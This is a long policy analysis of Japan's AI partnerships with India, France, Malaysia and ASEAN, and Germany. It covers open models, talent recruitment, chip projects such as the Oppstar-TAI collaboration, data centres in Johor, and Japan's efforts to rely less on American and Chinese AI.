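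This partnership could be useful to Japan even if the models stay small, because NII publishes its training texts and tests as well as the finished model. A company that downloads one of Alibaba's Qwen models gets the parameters but not the training texts, so it cannot fully check what the model learned or retrain it from scratch. Researchers with enough computing power can do both with a fully open model. If Japan and India developed a good one together, neither country could cut off the other's access to it.

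Japan and India also share some technical problems. A language model processes text in fragments, and a system designed mainly for English may split a single Hindi or Japanese word into many pieces. This makes the model slower and more expensive to use in those languages. Researchers in both countries have had to develop better ways to divide text, and to find enough good writing in languages less common online than English. They can share methods, although Hindi texts will do little to improve a model's Japanese.

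Sarvam and Preferred Networks agreed to cooperate "across the full AI technology stack", according to the leaders' statement. That covers more at Preferred Networks than at most model developers, because the company also designs its own processors, called MN-Core. It has been developing a version for running trained language models. If Sarvam used such chips to serve its Indian customers, Preferred Networks would have a foreign buyer, and both companies would need fewer Nvidia processors.

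This is possible, but the companies have not promised it. A customer that switches from Nvidia has to adapt its software, and Preferred Networks has neither Nvidia's sales nor its large community of programmers. The foreign ministry's fact sheet describes the memorandum more narrowly, as an agreement to develop generative AI. Neither government's account includes an investment, an order for chips or a date for a joint model.

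Before a Japanese office could use Sarvam 105B as a backup for an American model, someone would have to improve its Japanese, test it and support it in Japan. Preferred Networks is well placed to do this, but it might rather sell its own model.

### The goal of 500 AI professionals

Japan aims to invite 500 highly skilled AI professionals from India by 2030, or about 100 a year. The foreign ministers set the goal in January 2026, and Takaichi and Modi repeated it in July. The July statement, as published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the routes as joint research, internships, jobs "and other pathways".

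The governments did not define "AI professional" or say how long those invited must stay. "Inviting" could mean a permanent job at Sony or a few weeks in a university laboratory. If short research visits count, Japan could reach the target without adding many engineers to its companies. The governments also published no baseline, so it is unclear whether the 500 would be in addition to the Indians who already move to Japan for such work each year.

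Most of the programmes already existed. LOTUS supports exchanges of young scientists between Japan and India, and ASPIRE pays for joint work between leading research groups. The Japanese foreign ministry's *日印デジタル・パートナーシップ2.0* says that in August 2025 the two countries also agreed to hold internships and job fairs in India and to bring Japanese companies' training courses to more Indian universities. The July summit statement said that more Indians were taking part in LOTUS, but not how many there were or how many worked on AI.

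The leaders did not create a special visa. An Indian engineer with a job offer can apply for Japan's ordinary work status for engineers or for its "highly skilled professional" status. For the second, Japan awards points for degrees, salary and experience, and people with high scores can get permanent residence sooner. Visas are therefore probably not the main obstacle to recruiting them. American technology companies recruit the same people, usually pay more and work in English. One of the 15 company agreements on METI's list covers online Japanese lessons, which suggests that language is still a problem.

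The target of 500 people is tiny next to Japan's projected shortage of IT workers. In 2019 Japan's industry ministry projected that the country could lack about 450,000 by 2030, or 790,000 if demand grew quickly. Even with the smaller shortage, 500 people would fill only about 0.1 per cent of the gap. The target is also small compared with the two governments' August 2025 goal of bringing 50,000 skilled or potentially skilled Indians to Japan within five years.

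Still, a few hundred excellent people can matter in AI. DeepSeek reportedly had only about 200 employees when it developed V3. If Japan attracted 50 engineers who had trained large models and put them to work at Noetra or Preferred Networks, they could make more difference than thousands of ordinary programmers. But India has few such engineers and wants them for BharatGen and Sarvam.

Sahdev objected, from the Indian side, that sending 500 engineers to Japan would take them away from India. He thought the exchange would be good for India if they later came back with new skills. Japan, however, would gain most if they stayed.

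Japanese companies can avoid some of this conflict by employing Indians in India. Takaichi and Modi agreed to encourage them to do more AI research there, and several have started doing so or signed agreements. Fujitsu will work with the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi to make AI more reliable and its answers easier to explain, according to METI. Mitsubishi Electric has agreed to do joint research and exchange staff with the Indian Institute of Technology Hyderabad. NTT DATA announced in 2025 that it was expanding a centre in Bengaluru for AI and quantum computing. Engineers hired in India don't need a visa or fluent Japanese, but they can also leave for jobs at Google or Microsoft without relocating.

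## France: government talks on national AI capability and security uses

Takaichi and President Emmanuel Macron issued Japan's AI agreement with France in Tokyo on 1 April 2026, three months before Japan's joint statement with India. The French agreement gives more space to military uses than the Indian statement does. Senior officials met in Paris in June to follow it up. The Japanese foreign ministry's list of companies in Paris did not include France's Mistral, Europe's best-known developer of language models. The leaders welcomed one company-level agreement, between Sakana AI and the non-profit Current AI. By early December, Sakana had not announced anything built under that agreement.

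Macron, a centrist, has led France since 2017 and must leave office in May 2027.

### The three parts of the April statement

On safety and international governance, the leaders mostly reaffirmed their governments' existing positions, including support for the Hiroshima AI Process. They wanted their AI safety institutes to do more joint research on testing and security, according to the French text of the statement, the Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Déclaration conjointe franco-japonaise sur la coopération dans le domaine de l’intelligence artificielle*.

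The leaders were more specific about AI in the armed forces, listing greater precision, faster analysis, fewer human errors and a smaller need for personnel among its possible benefits. The last matters to Japan, whose armed forces have missed their recruitment targets for years. The leaders acknowledged that military AI raises unresolved problems and promised to coordinate in the international talks on autonomous weapons, but they did not rule out any weapon.

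The part on economic security, research and innovation is most relevant to Japan's dependence. Takaichi and Macron called for joint ventures between AI companies, a wider range of models, especially multilingual ones, and easier access to each other's markets. They also agreed to examine each country's strengths and weaknesses in AI, as Japan later did with India. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs left this out of its one-page summary, so it may not have been a priority.

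The leaders also wanted to look into closer cooperation on chips, cloud computing, data-centre equipment and undersea cables. The two countries are rivals in cables. The main competitors of Japan's NEC include Alcatel Submarine Networks, which the French state took over in 2024.

In the last part of the statement, on capacity building, they promised to help other countries develop their own AI skills, and to support more languages in chatbots and better ways to detect AI-generated content. They did not name any country that would receive this help. The statement includes no budget or numerical targets.

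Joint research may get money from the European Union instead. The leaders welcomed Japan's coming association with Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, in their general declaration of the same day (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, *Déclaration conjointe*, 2026). Japanese universities should then be able to apply alongside French universities for some EU grants, although the programme ends in 2027. The two economy ministers also agreed to connect their start-up schemes, J-Startup and French Tech, in METI's *Joint Statement of Intent* (2026).

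### Was the aim to depend less on China?

Three days before the summit, the Japanese business newspaper Nikkei reported that Japan and France wanted to reduce their dependence on China, though the leaders' own wording was more general. *Japan and France to Cooperate on Dual-Use AI Technologies* (Seo, 2026) summarised the Nikkei report for a South Korean newspaper.

| Subject | Nikkei's report, 29 March | Joint statement, 1 April |
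|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Less dependence on China for AI chips and other key components | "Diversified" partners and suppliers, with no country named |
| Languages | Models for many languages, including Khmer | Multilingual models, with no language named |
| Companies | Officials to review the progress of business projects | A general call for cooperation and joint ventures |

Nikkei's example of chips is odd, because Japan depends on China for materials, not for AI processors. Kyodo's summit report in the South China Morning Post (2026) linked China to a separate road map on critical minerals, which it mentioned alongside the AI dialogue. Macron, too, was talking about energy and resources when he called reducing dependence on specific countries a shared challenge, according to Jiji Press' *Macron Cites De-risking as Shared Challenge for France, Japan* (2026).

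Both governments had reasons not to name particular countries. Macron had visited China in December, and Japan was uneasy about Europe's growing closeness to Beijing, according to The Star's *Takaichi, Macron reaffirm cooperation at Tokyo summit ahead of G7* (2026). Japan also had little to gain from describing its American ally as a risk. According to Nikkei, France asked for an AI statement, and Macron particularly values cooperation among the G7's mid-sized powers without the United States. When the two governments agreed to "diversified" suppliers, Japan was probably thinking mainly of China, while France was probably thinking at least as much of the United States.

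In the general declaration, the leaders also said that export controls should be narrow, non-discriminatory and in line with international law. The *Japan-France Summit Meeting and Working Dinner (Summary)*, from the Prime Minister's Office of Japan, shows that they were worried about critical minerals, and so presumably about China. Ten weeks later the United States barred all foreigners, including those from allied countries, from using two of Anthropic's models, a ban that is hard to reconcile with the same standard.

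### The Paris meeting of 19 June

Japanese and French officials held their first High-Level Dialogue on AI a week after that order, while both models were still offline. Three days earlier, Takaichi and Macron had spoken for 20 minutes at the G7 summit in Evian and agreed to cooperate more on economic security and advanced technology, according to Jiji Press' *Japan, France Leaders Agree to Deepen Cooperation* (2026).

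Takeshi Akahori, Japan's senior deputy minister for foreign affairs, chaired the Paris meeting with David Bertolotti, the deputy secretary general of the French foreign ministry. In April the leaders had planned for the secretary general, one rank above Bertolotti, to lead the French side. The talks were still at a higher level than Japan's first AI dialogue with India, which a deputy assistant minister chaired.

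*1st Japan-France High-Level Dialogue on AI* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2026) lists Japanese participants from the Ministry of Defense, the Cabinet Office and the ministries for communications, education and industry. The French participants came from the economy, research and environment ministries and the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which coordinates security policy for the prime minister.

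The ministry said the officials discussed the importance of "ensuring the national capabilities to continue operating AI by themselves". It did not mention the American order. Japan's Cabinet published the draft of its second AI plan, which aims for open AI sovereignty, on the day of the meeting, so Japanese officials would probably have raised the subject even without the order.

A hospital that wants to operate AI by itself could download an open-weight model and run it on its own servers or on servers rented from a domestic cloud company. It would need engineers to install, test and fix the model, which would gradually fall behind newer ones unless someone kept supplying better versions.

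The officials also discussed dual-use AI, cooperation in the Global South and the AI summit that Japan wants to host. They agreed to continue the dialogue, but the ministry reported no joint project and no date for a second round.

### What France can offer

Companies joined the officials for the second half of the meeting. SoftBank, Sakana AI and Preferred Networks came from Japan, with the trading house Mitsubishi Corporation and Asilla, whose software looks for unusual behaviour in security-camera footage. The French side was a mixed group:

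- Atos is an IT services company that agreed in 2025 to sell its supercomputer business to the French state.
- Scaleway rents out cloud computing and belongs to the telecoms group Iliad.
- Harmattan AI makes military drones.
- Gobano Robotics works on robots.
- Current AI is the non-profit that has a memorandum with Sakana.

The ministry did not explain Mistral's absence, which may have been for a mundane reason such as a scheduling conflict. Japanese developers can use Mistral's open-weight models without diplomatic talks. A Tokyo company could train one further on Japanese text, as several have done with Alibaba's Qwen, and so avoid building on a Chinese model. Training a new model together, or getting guaranteed access to the products Mistral does not publish, would require a contract with Mistral.

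France also has more experience than Japan of keeping foreign cloud companies out of sensitive work. The French cybersecurity agency certifies cloud services under its SecNumCloud scheme, which limits non-European ownership and requires protection from foreign laws such as the American CLOUD Act. French ministries are supposed to use certified services for their most sensitive data. If Japan applied a similar rule to its Government Cloud, the four American suppliers would not qualify in their present form, leaving only Sakura Internet. Japan might therefore benefit more from studying French rules than from using French servers, because most of those servers are in Europe, where Japanese data would come under European law.

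Even with these companies, France still depends on American chips. In 2025, Mistral announced a data centre near Paris with 18,000 Nvidia processors, and Scaleway also rents out Nvidia processors. A French service could protect a Japanese customer if Washington restricted American models again, but if it restricted chips, France would be looking for supplies at the same time as Japan.

France sent INRIA, its national computer science research institute, to the Paris talks. INRIA researchers developed scikit-learn, one of the most widely used free tools for machine learning. The institute has also worked with German researchers on a report proposing how Europe could build its own industrial AI, according to Institut Mines-Télécom's *Franco-German dialogue between AI industry leaders*. Japan and France already have a joint computer science laboratory in Tokyo. Its partners, including Japan's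 National Institute of Informatics, reaffirmed their cooperation before Macron visited, according to the University of Tokyo. The National Institute of Informatics also works with India's BharatGen.

France also has AI partners other than Japan. On 17 July, France and Germany announced a partnership on AI security and development, with some projects already in preparation, according to MLex's *Franco-German AI security and development partnership announced* (2026).

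### Sakana AI, Current AI and a model for Khmer

David Ha, Ren Ito and Llion Jones founded Sakana AI in Tokyo in 2023. Its main product, Fugu, gets several AI models to work together. A coordinating model splits up a difficult request, sends each piece to a model that is likely to do it well, and combines the results. If one supplier's models become unavailable, the coordinator can use another's. *Sovereign AI After Fugu*, from the Tokyo think tank the Institute of Geoeconomics, argues that this approach could matter for middle powers that want their own AI, though the institute wanted independent tests of Fugu's performance. That performance is limited by the models available to Fugu, so losing all the American ones at once would reduce it.

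Current AI pays for AI that anyone can use. Its chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, wants a free "public alternative" to the big companies' products, comparable to the World Wide Web, according to *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). The French government gave it €100 million to start. Current AI hopes to raise $2.5 billion over five years, but in July 2026 it had commitments of a little over $400 million and had only just begun to spend. It had already announced $400 million in February 2025, when Sakana was one of its supporters (Current AI, *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership*, 2025).

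The two organisations agreed to cooperate on research, development and demonstrations, according to Seo. In the French text of their statement, the leaders hoped this would help bring AI to "countries of the South". Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs used the broader term "third countries" in the Japanese text.

The American companies Google and Salesforce are among Current AI's funders, and both have invested in Sakana AI. Sakana AI also agreed to use Google's Gemini and Gemma models in its research and products. Current AI's backers do not expect a financial return, and Gemma is an open-weight model that Google cannot switch off remotely, so neither partner is simply under Google's control. But the partnership falls short of being an alternative to the American AI industry.

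About 17 million people speak Khmer, most of them in Cambodia. To build a good Khmer model, a developer would collect text and recordings, train an existing open-weight model further on them, and ask Khmer speakers to test the result. Relatively little Khmer text is online, and good tests are scarce. The Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language* describes the same shortage of data, tools and tests for many of the world's 7,000 languages.

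Sakana has some of the skills for this. In March it announced a method for adapting very large open models to particular countries, and used it to make Namazu, its model for Japan. A Khmer version would probably never earn back its costs, so public or charitable money such as Current AI's would be useful. But Nikkei reported only that the two governments would call on companies to make such models, and did not mention a subsidy.

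Sakana AI announces even small changes to its chatbot on its blog, but by early December it had posted nothing there about a Khmer model or work with Current AI. In September Current AI joined a coalition organised by the Gates Foundation to help 3.4 billion more people use AI in their own languages within five years. Mistral, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and India's Sarvam and BharatGen also joined. No Japanese organisation, including Sakana, was on the list of members. A Khmer model could win Japan goodwill in Cambodia, but it would do almost nothing to reduce Japanese offices' reliance on American models.

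Sakana has also made little use of the French market. On 2 December, eight months after Takaichi and Macron called for easier access to each other's markets, it launched a phone app in eight countries and territories, including the United States and Singapore but not France. A day later it offered start-ups free credit for its models but excluded companies operating in the European Union, because it was not yet ready to comply with EU privacy law.

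### Dual-use AI and defence at home

Software that finds flooded roads in satellite pictures can be retrained to find tanks. Dual-use AI appeals to governments because civilian customers help pay for technology that the armed forces can also use. Nikkei pointed to the war in Ukraine, where both drones and the analysis of battlefield information rely on AI.

Harmattan AI's presence in Paris suggests that drones were part of the discussion, but disinformation may be an easier area for joint work to start in. The French security secretariat, which attended the meeting, includes Viginum, an agency that tracks foreign manipulation of social media. Sakana has built a system for Japan's communications ministry that maps what is spreading on social media and helps judge whether it is false. The leaders had also named information manipulation as a shared concern in April. The two governments have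 not announced a joint project on disinformation.

On 27 November, Sakana AI set up a subsidiary, Sakana Defense, to build on its work for Japan's Ministry of Defense, which includes research on using several AI systems to speed up reporting and resource allocation. Sakana AI argued that Japan needs to develop, own and operate more of its critical defence technology at home, a view France has long held about its own weapons. Countries with this outlook can share research and test results, but they won't want to rely on each other for finished systems.

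Sakana AI's foreign ties in this field are mainly American. Its senior advisers include Michael Rogers, a retired US admiral who headed the National Security Agency, and Tom Moran, a former CIA station chief. In its defence policy, the company rules out mass domestic surveillance and weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. Any drone it developed with Harmattan AI would therefore need a person involved in decisions to attack.

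## Malaysia and Southeast Asia: a platform for companies

Japan left more of its AI partnership with Malaysia to companies than it did with India or France. On 10 June 2026, two days before the American order against Anthropic, Takaichi and Malaysian Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim agreed in Tokyo to create a Japan-Malaysia AI Platform. It is mainly meant to connect Japanese and Malaysian companies that could use AI on problems such as crop losses or traffic. Officials met in July, but as of early December the two governments do not appear to have announced a project from the platform.

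Anwar became prime minister in November 2022, at the head of a multi-party coalition.

### One paragraph in a joint statement

The *Japan-Malaysia Joint Statement* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2026) covers AI in one of its 27 paragraphs. Takaichi and Anwar intended the platform "primarily as a mechanism between Japanese and Malaysian AI-related companies", including start-ups, but left room for other cooperation. Japan promised with India and France to look for weak points in AI supply, but made no such promise on AI with Malaysia. Takaichi and Anwar also did not mention access to frontier models or computing power.

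If a group of Malaysian rice farmers kept losing crops to disease, officials could introduce them to a Japanese start-up whose software spots sick plants in drone pictures. The farmers and the start-up would then have to negotiate a price and sign a contract themselves. This approach costs the governments little and could produce something useful quickly, but only where a company expects to make money.

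The two governments signed five documents during Anwar's visit, on subjects including maritime safety, energy and medical devices, according to *Japan-Malaysia Summit Meeting and Luncheon Meeting (Summary)* (Prime Minister's Office of Japan). None was about AI. *PM Anwar's Visit Opens New Chapter in Malaysia-Japan Tech, Energy Ties* (Kasan Anuar, 2026), a report by the Malaysian news agency Bernama, described the platform a little more broadly than the leaders did, including research institutions and the training of skilled workers.

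The platform's first meeting, held online on 16 July, looked much like a government dialogue, and Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed only officials as participants. Takahiro Hanada, who had chaired the first AI dialogue with India, led the Japanese side. The Malaysians hoped for Japanese technology in farming, food security, AI education and transport, and Japanese ministries told them about companies working in these areas.

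The officials left Japan's embassy in Kuala Lumpur and MyDIGITAL, an agency of Malaysia's digital ministry, to match companies. They also agreed to continue government talks on AI governance and security. The Malaysian dialogue therefore differs from the Indian and French ones in emphasis.

Malaysia reorganised its side soon afterwards, when Anwar launched AI Malaysia on 28 July, according to MyDIGITAL's *Official launch of AI Malaysia* (2026). GovInsider's *Malaysia sets up permanent corporation and safety institute* reported that this permanent state corporation builds on the work of the National AI Office, which had taken part in the meeting twelve days earlier. A permanent body could be a steadier partner for Japan, although the change may have slowed the platform's first months.

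Japan was already matching companies in Malaysia before the platform existed. In February, its trade-promotion agency, JETRO, and both governments held an event in Malaysia at which start-ups offered solutions to problems set by large companies. The event attracted 111 applications, according to JETRO's *"Malaysia–Japan Fast Track Pitch 2025" Held for the First Time in Malaysia* (2026). The Exchange Asia's *Japan Eyes More Investment In Malaysia's Digital, High-Tech Sectors* reported that Japan was also preparing a separate matching service for start-ups across the region. The platform will be useful only if it achieves something these programmes would not.

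### A chip for railway cameras

In the same paragraph, Takaichi and Anwar welcomed a "private-sector-led strategic collaboration framework" on AI and semiconductors that would also help cut emissions. They did not name its members, but it is probably an agreement between Oppstar, a Malaysian chip designer, and Tokyo Artisan Intelligence (TAI), a Japanese AI company. The companies signed a "strategic collaboration framework" for energy-saving AI chips in Kuala Lumpur on 19 June, according to Bernama's *Malaysia Leads SEA Semiconductor Industry, Draws Global Partnerships* (2026). That was nine days after the summit, so the leaders may have welcomed the agreement before it was signed.

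The companies are developing chips for "edge" computing, in which a model runs inside a device. A camera beside a railway line, for example, must recognise a person on the track within moments, and its connection may not be good enough to send video to a data centre. TAI provides the software that interprets the pictures, and Oppstar turns it into a chip design. Engineers can reconfigure some of the chip's circuits after manufacture to suit a different model.

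Oppstar's work also includes designing the package and testing the finished chips (The Star, *Oppstar in Japan’s TAI chip collaboration*, 2026). By July, TAI had finished validating a test chip called Sting Ray with help from Oppstar and the Taiwanese manufacturer UMC (Hsiao, *Japanese startup completes AI chip validation with Oppstar and UMC support*, 2026).

The sums are small. In May, Oppstar agreed to design a reconfigurable AI chip for a Yokohama company for 11.5 million ringgit, and expected to finish within 20 months, according to The Star's *Oppstar wins AI chip contract* (2026). The newspaper did not name the customer, but its description fits TAI. DIGITIMES's *Malaysia's Oppstar revises AI chip deal, formalizes US$2.9 million design contract* put the value at US$2.9 million, roughly a thousandth of this year's Japanese state aid for the robot model that Noetra is developing.

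A chip like this could replace some of the small computers Nvidia sells for cameras and robots, but it could not train a large model or run one for thousands of office workers. Still, the project would give Japan an AI chip designed and made without an American or Chinese company in the lead, which is more than most of the government agreements have produced.

### American data centres and Chinese customers

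Malaysia has become one of Asia's main locations for data centres, largely because of its neighbour Singapore. Singapore paused approvals for new data centres from 2019 to 2022 because they used so much electricity and land. Developers instead built across the strait in the Malaysian state of Johor, where electricity and land were cheaper and the cables to Singapore were short. By 2025, Johor had more than half a gigawatt of data centre capacity in operation and several times that amount planned. The capacity in operation was over twice what NTT runs in all of India.

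American companies are paying for much of this growth. Between 2023 and 2024, Amazon announced plans to invest $6.2 billion in Malaysia, Oracle $6.5 billion, Microsoft $2.2 billion and Google $2 billion, in most cases over several years. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, planned about $2.1 billion.

Japan is a smaller investor. Malaysia approved 7.6 billion ringgit (about $1.9 billion) of Japanese investment across all industries in 2025 (Embassy of Japan in Malaysia, *Malaysia and Japan Strengthen Industrial Partnership Through Strategic Cooperation Seminar*, 2026). Japan was the fourth-largest foreign source but accounted for less than 2 per cent of all approved investment, foreign and domestic. NTT has data centres near Kuala Lumpur, and Japan's ambassador, Noriyuki Shikata, said Japanese firms were eager to invest more in AI infrastructure and cloud computing, though he gave no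 figures for either (Lim, *Japan's Updated FOIP Complements Malaysia's Digital Hub Aspirations*, 2026).

Most large AI data centres need American processors, and American export controls still apply to them after they reach Malaysia. An owner in Johor cannot legally send a restricted Nvidia processor to China without the US government's permission, but a Chinese company may be able to rent the same processor in Malaysia. In June 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train AI models on rented servers there.

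This has made Washington suspicious of Malaysia. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced limits on how many advanced chips Malaysia and many other countries could buy. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before the limits took effect, but still worried about smuggling. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring permits to export American AI chips or move them through the country. Malaysia's AI industry is much larger than its own technology would support, but its growth depends on decisions in Washington.

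Chinese technology is an alternative for Malaysia, but a politically difficult one. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system that would use 3,000 chips from Huawei, a Chinese company targeted by many American export controls. Her office withdrew the remarks a day later, and the trade ministry described the system as a private project.

### Why Malaysia wants Japan as well

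Malaysia is strong in the last stages of chip production. Its factories have 13 per cent of the world market for testing and packaging chips, Deputy Trade Minister Sim Tze Tzin said at the Oppstar signing, according to Bernama. This work usually earns less than chip design, and Sim said Malaysia wanted to "create, own and co-create" the technology instead of following other countries' plans.

Japan can help with that because its companies make the materials and machines that chip factories need. In a speech in Tokyo, Anwar said these complemented Malaysia's own skills (Kasan Anuar, *Malaysia, Japan Can Strengthen Regional Tech Supply Chains*, 2026). He called Japanese support critical to Malaysia's progress in semiconductors, AI and quantum computing (The Star, *Japan's support crucial in Malaysia's push into advanced technology, says PM*, 2026). Under the Look East Policy, which began in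 1982, Malaysia has sent many students and trainees to Japan. Several Japanese chip companies, including Renesas and Rohm, have plants in Malaysia.

Anwar does not want Japan to replace Malaysia's other partners. At the Oppstar signing, Sim said companies from Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, China and the United States wanted to work with Malaysia. In May the government gave Oppstar and two other Malaysian firms access to processor designs from Arm, a British company, according to the Ministry of Economy's *Government Strengthens National IC Design Capability Through Malaysia–Arm Strategic Partnership* (2026). Japan's SoftBank owns most of Arm, so it gains from that deal too.

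Anwar warned against the "weaponisation of trade and technology" during his June visit, Kasan Anuar reported. Takaichi used almost the same words in India a few weeks later. But Malaysia has no military alliance with the United States, and China is its largest trading partner. It can balance the two countries against each other as suppliers, while Japan has to work much more closely with the United States.

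The most concrete result of Anwar's visit was a 20-year contract for Malaysia's state oil company, Petronas, to supply liquefied natural gas to JERA, Japan's largest power generator. Malaysia already provides about 15 per cent of Japan's imports of the fuel. Japanese data centres will need much more electricity, so the contract may do more for Japan's AI than the platform does, although neither government presented it as AI policy.

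Malaysia can also help Japan rely less on China for minerals. The Australian company Lynas, which has Japanese state backing, separates rare earths at a plant on Malaysia's east coast. In 2025 the plant began producing small amounts of dysprosium and terbium, two of the heavy rare earths for which Japan depends on China. Takaichi and Anwar agreed to strengthen rare-earth supply chains and to work on them with countries such as Australia and France.

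### Japan's offer to the whole region

The platform belongs to a wider programme with the 11-member Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). In 2024 Fumio Kishida, then Japan's prime minister, was preparing to offer to help ASEAN members train language models in their own languages, according to The Star's *Japan to help South-East Asia develop AI* (2024). Takaichi proposed a broader version, the ASEAN-Japan Co-Creation Initiative for AI, in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025, five days after she took office.

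The initiative has four parts, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *ASEAN-Japan Co-Creation Initiative for Artificial Intelligence (AI)* sets out on a single page:

- **AI solutions:** a platform for solving social problems, and projects with companies through the aid agency JICA.
- **Rules:** help with national AI strategies and laws, and cooperation through the Hiroshima AI Process.
- **People:** training, help with finding jobs, and work on AI security.
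- **Infrastructure:** research on models for local languages and cultures, and systems for combining data.

The ministry's outline includes no budget or deadline. The Malaysian platform resembles a national version of the first part.

Digital ministers from Japan and ASEAN took the initiative further in Hanoi on 15 January 2026, agreeing to cooperate on new AI models and on preparing related laws, according to Bernama's *Japan, ASEAN Agree To Cooperate On AI Development* (2026). They also agreed to cooperate on data centres, digital security and training, according to *Japan backs ASEAN’s needs-driven AI initiative* (2026), a Jiji Press analysis published by Tuoi Tre News. Yoshimasa Hayashi, Japan's communications minister, said many of his counterparts wanted to avoid "excessive reliance on foreign systems", though a Japanese system would also be foreign to them.

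The ASEAN–Japan Digital Ministers' Joint Statement (2026), published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, refers in its preamble to ASEAN's existing voluntary guides on AI governance. The ministers did not agree on a common law. Japan's lenient AI Act is an easy model for governments that want to attract AI companies, but it is less useful to those that want strict enforcement.

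Japan has since made separate arrangements with several ASEAN members.

| Country | Date in 2026 | Arrangement | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambodia | 15 January | Agreement between ministers | A language model for Khmer |
| Philippines | 28 May | Joint declaration of intent | Models for local languages, robots, small businesses, training |
| Malaysia | 10 June | AI platform | Matching companies, governance, security |
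| Vietnam | 30 October | Workshop | Governance and risk management |

The Khmer agreement came before Japan's talks with France about models for less-served languages. The Philippine declaration adds robotics, where Japanese companies have more to sell than in chatbots. The declaration expands on a 2023 memorandum on communications technology, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Signing of Joint Declaration of Intent* (2026), but the ministry announced no funding.

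At the workshop in Quang Ninh City, Vietnam, officials, researchers and companies discussed how to apply the Hiroshima principles, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnam, Japan step up cooperation on safe, trusted AI* (2026). Vietnam had a practical reason to be interested, since it passed its own AI law in December 2025. One Vietnamese speaker discussed "strategic autonomy" in an open AI system, which is close to the Japanese Cabinet's aim. FPT, a Vietnamese technology company that took part, already rents out AI computing power in Japan, using Nvidia processors.

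### Made to order, but from whose parts?

Jiji's analysis contrasted the "pre-packaged" AI that the United States and China sell abroad with Japan's "made-to-order" approach. The US Department of Commerce, for example, has invited groups of companies to put together "full-stack" exports, from chips to applications, for countries including Malaysia. A ministry in Kuala Lumpur could buy everything from one American group, which would be convenient but would leave it exposed to changes in Washington's rules.

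Japan cannot offer a full AI stack of its own, but it can adapt AI to a particular language or job. In 2024 Sony's research company agreed to help AI Singapore, a state programme, test its SEA-LION models for South-East Asian languages, starting with Tamil. The consumer-goods company Kao is developing a model in Thailand to predict the spread of dengue fever. Its researchers have had to catch mosquitoes for the project, which is fieldwork that Google is unlikely to do for a single customer.

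For ordinary language tasks, Japan has less of an advantage. ChatGPT and Gemini already write good Malay, and Malaysia has its own model, ILMU. Developers can also use strong Chinese open-weight models for free. In November 2025 AI Singapore released a version of SEA-LION based on Alibaba's Qwen, after building earlier versions on American models. A Japanese company making a Malay or Khmer model would face the same choice between American and Chinese base models, because Japanese models such as PLaMo specialise in Japanese and would often be a poor starting point.

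A Malaysian buyer might also notice that Japan's civil servants still use Anthropic and Amazon models. If Japanese models are not yet good enough to replace those in Japan's own government, they will be hard to sell to Malaysians on performance.

Japan is stronger in training and finance, though it has rivals. The University of Tsukuba opened a campus in Malaysia in 2024, and JICA has decades of experience in the region. Japanese state lenders could support data centres in South-East Asia as they have supported NTT's in India. But the $10 billion that Shikata cited as backing for Takaichi's Indo-Pacific policy is for energy and critical materials. The United States can also offer loans to buyers of American AI.

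In Fulcrum's *Japan-ASEAN’s vision for “Co-Creating” AI*, Angeline Tan, of a Malaysian think tank, and Kei Koga, of a university in Singapore, thought Japan could have a political advantage as a "more neutral partner" when some countries risked depending too much on Chinese technology. They also warned that the joint projects were at an early stage and did not guarantee autonomy. Japan is hardly neutral between Washington and Beijing, but it is too weak in AI to dominate its partners, which may be part of its appeal.

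Its most promising customers may be Japanese. About 10,000 Japanese companies operate in ASEAN countries, according to Jiji. A car-parts factory in Malaysia might want an assistant that can explain a Japanese engineer's instructions to Malay-speaking staff and connect to the parent company's records. A Japanese supplier that already serves the head office would have a good chance of winning that contract, even if its model did worse than Claude on general tests.

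## Germany, South Korea, other partners and the Hiroshima AI Process

On 28 October 2026, Takaichi and German Chancellor Friedrich Merz agreed in Tokyo to start a Japan-Germany AI High-Level Dialogue. They set no date for the first meeting, and it does not appear to have taken place by early December. Japan's digital cooperation with the European Union is older and more detailed, while its AI talks with South Korea, Britain and Brazil are at an early stage. When Japan discusses AI rules with its partners, it usually starts from the Hiroshima AI Process.

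Merz, a conservative Christian Democrat, has led Germany since May 2025 in a coalition with the Social Democrats.

### The agreement with Germany

Takaichi mentioned the dialogue in only one sentence at the joint press conference, according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan, and in that sentence she also said that Germany would work with Japan towards an AI summit in Japan. She did not say who would lead the dialogue or how often it would meet.

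The two leaders went a little further in their declaration on economic security, one of three documents they issued after a meeting of about half an hour. They wanted to hold the first session as early as possible, according to *高市首相とメルツ独首相が会談* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. They also planned to explore work on the safety of powerful models through Japan's AI Safety Institute and its German counterpart. Germany is pursuing similar work with Britain, according to the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce's *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*.

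Takaichi and Merz agreed that access to frontier models and cooperation on them were important among trusted partners. Japan had made much the same point with India in July. Germany's support adds some weight because Germany has Europe's largest economy and is a close American ally. But neither Germany nor India has a model like Mythos to share.

Merz said that Japan and Germany could together keep the great powers from doing whatever they wanted. Jiji Press' *Japanese, German Leaders Adopt Economic Security Declaration* (2026) took him to mean the United States as well as China and Russia. In their economic security declaration, the two leaders criticised "economic coercion" over critical minerals without naming any country.

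Government bodies exchanged nine documents during the visit, and companies, universities and research institutes exchanged another 21. None of the nine is specifically about AI, although one covers semiconductors. The most relevant company agreement is between NTT and SAP, Germany's largest software company, on business AI and a "sovereign cloud" of the kind NTT DATA plans for Indian financial companies.

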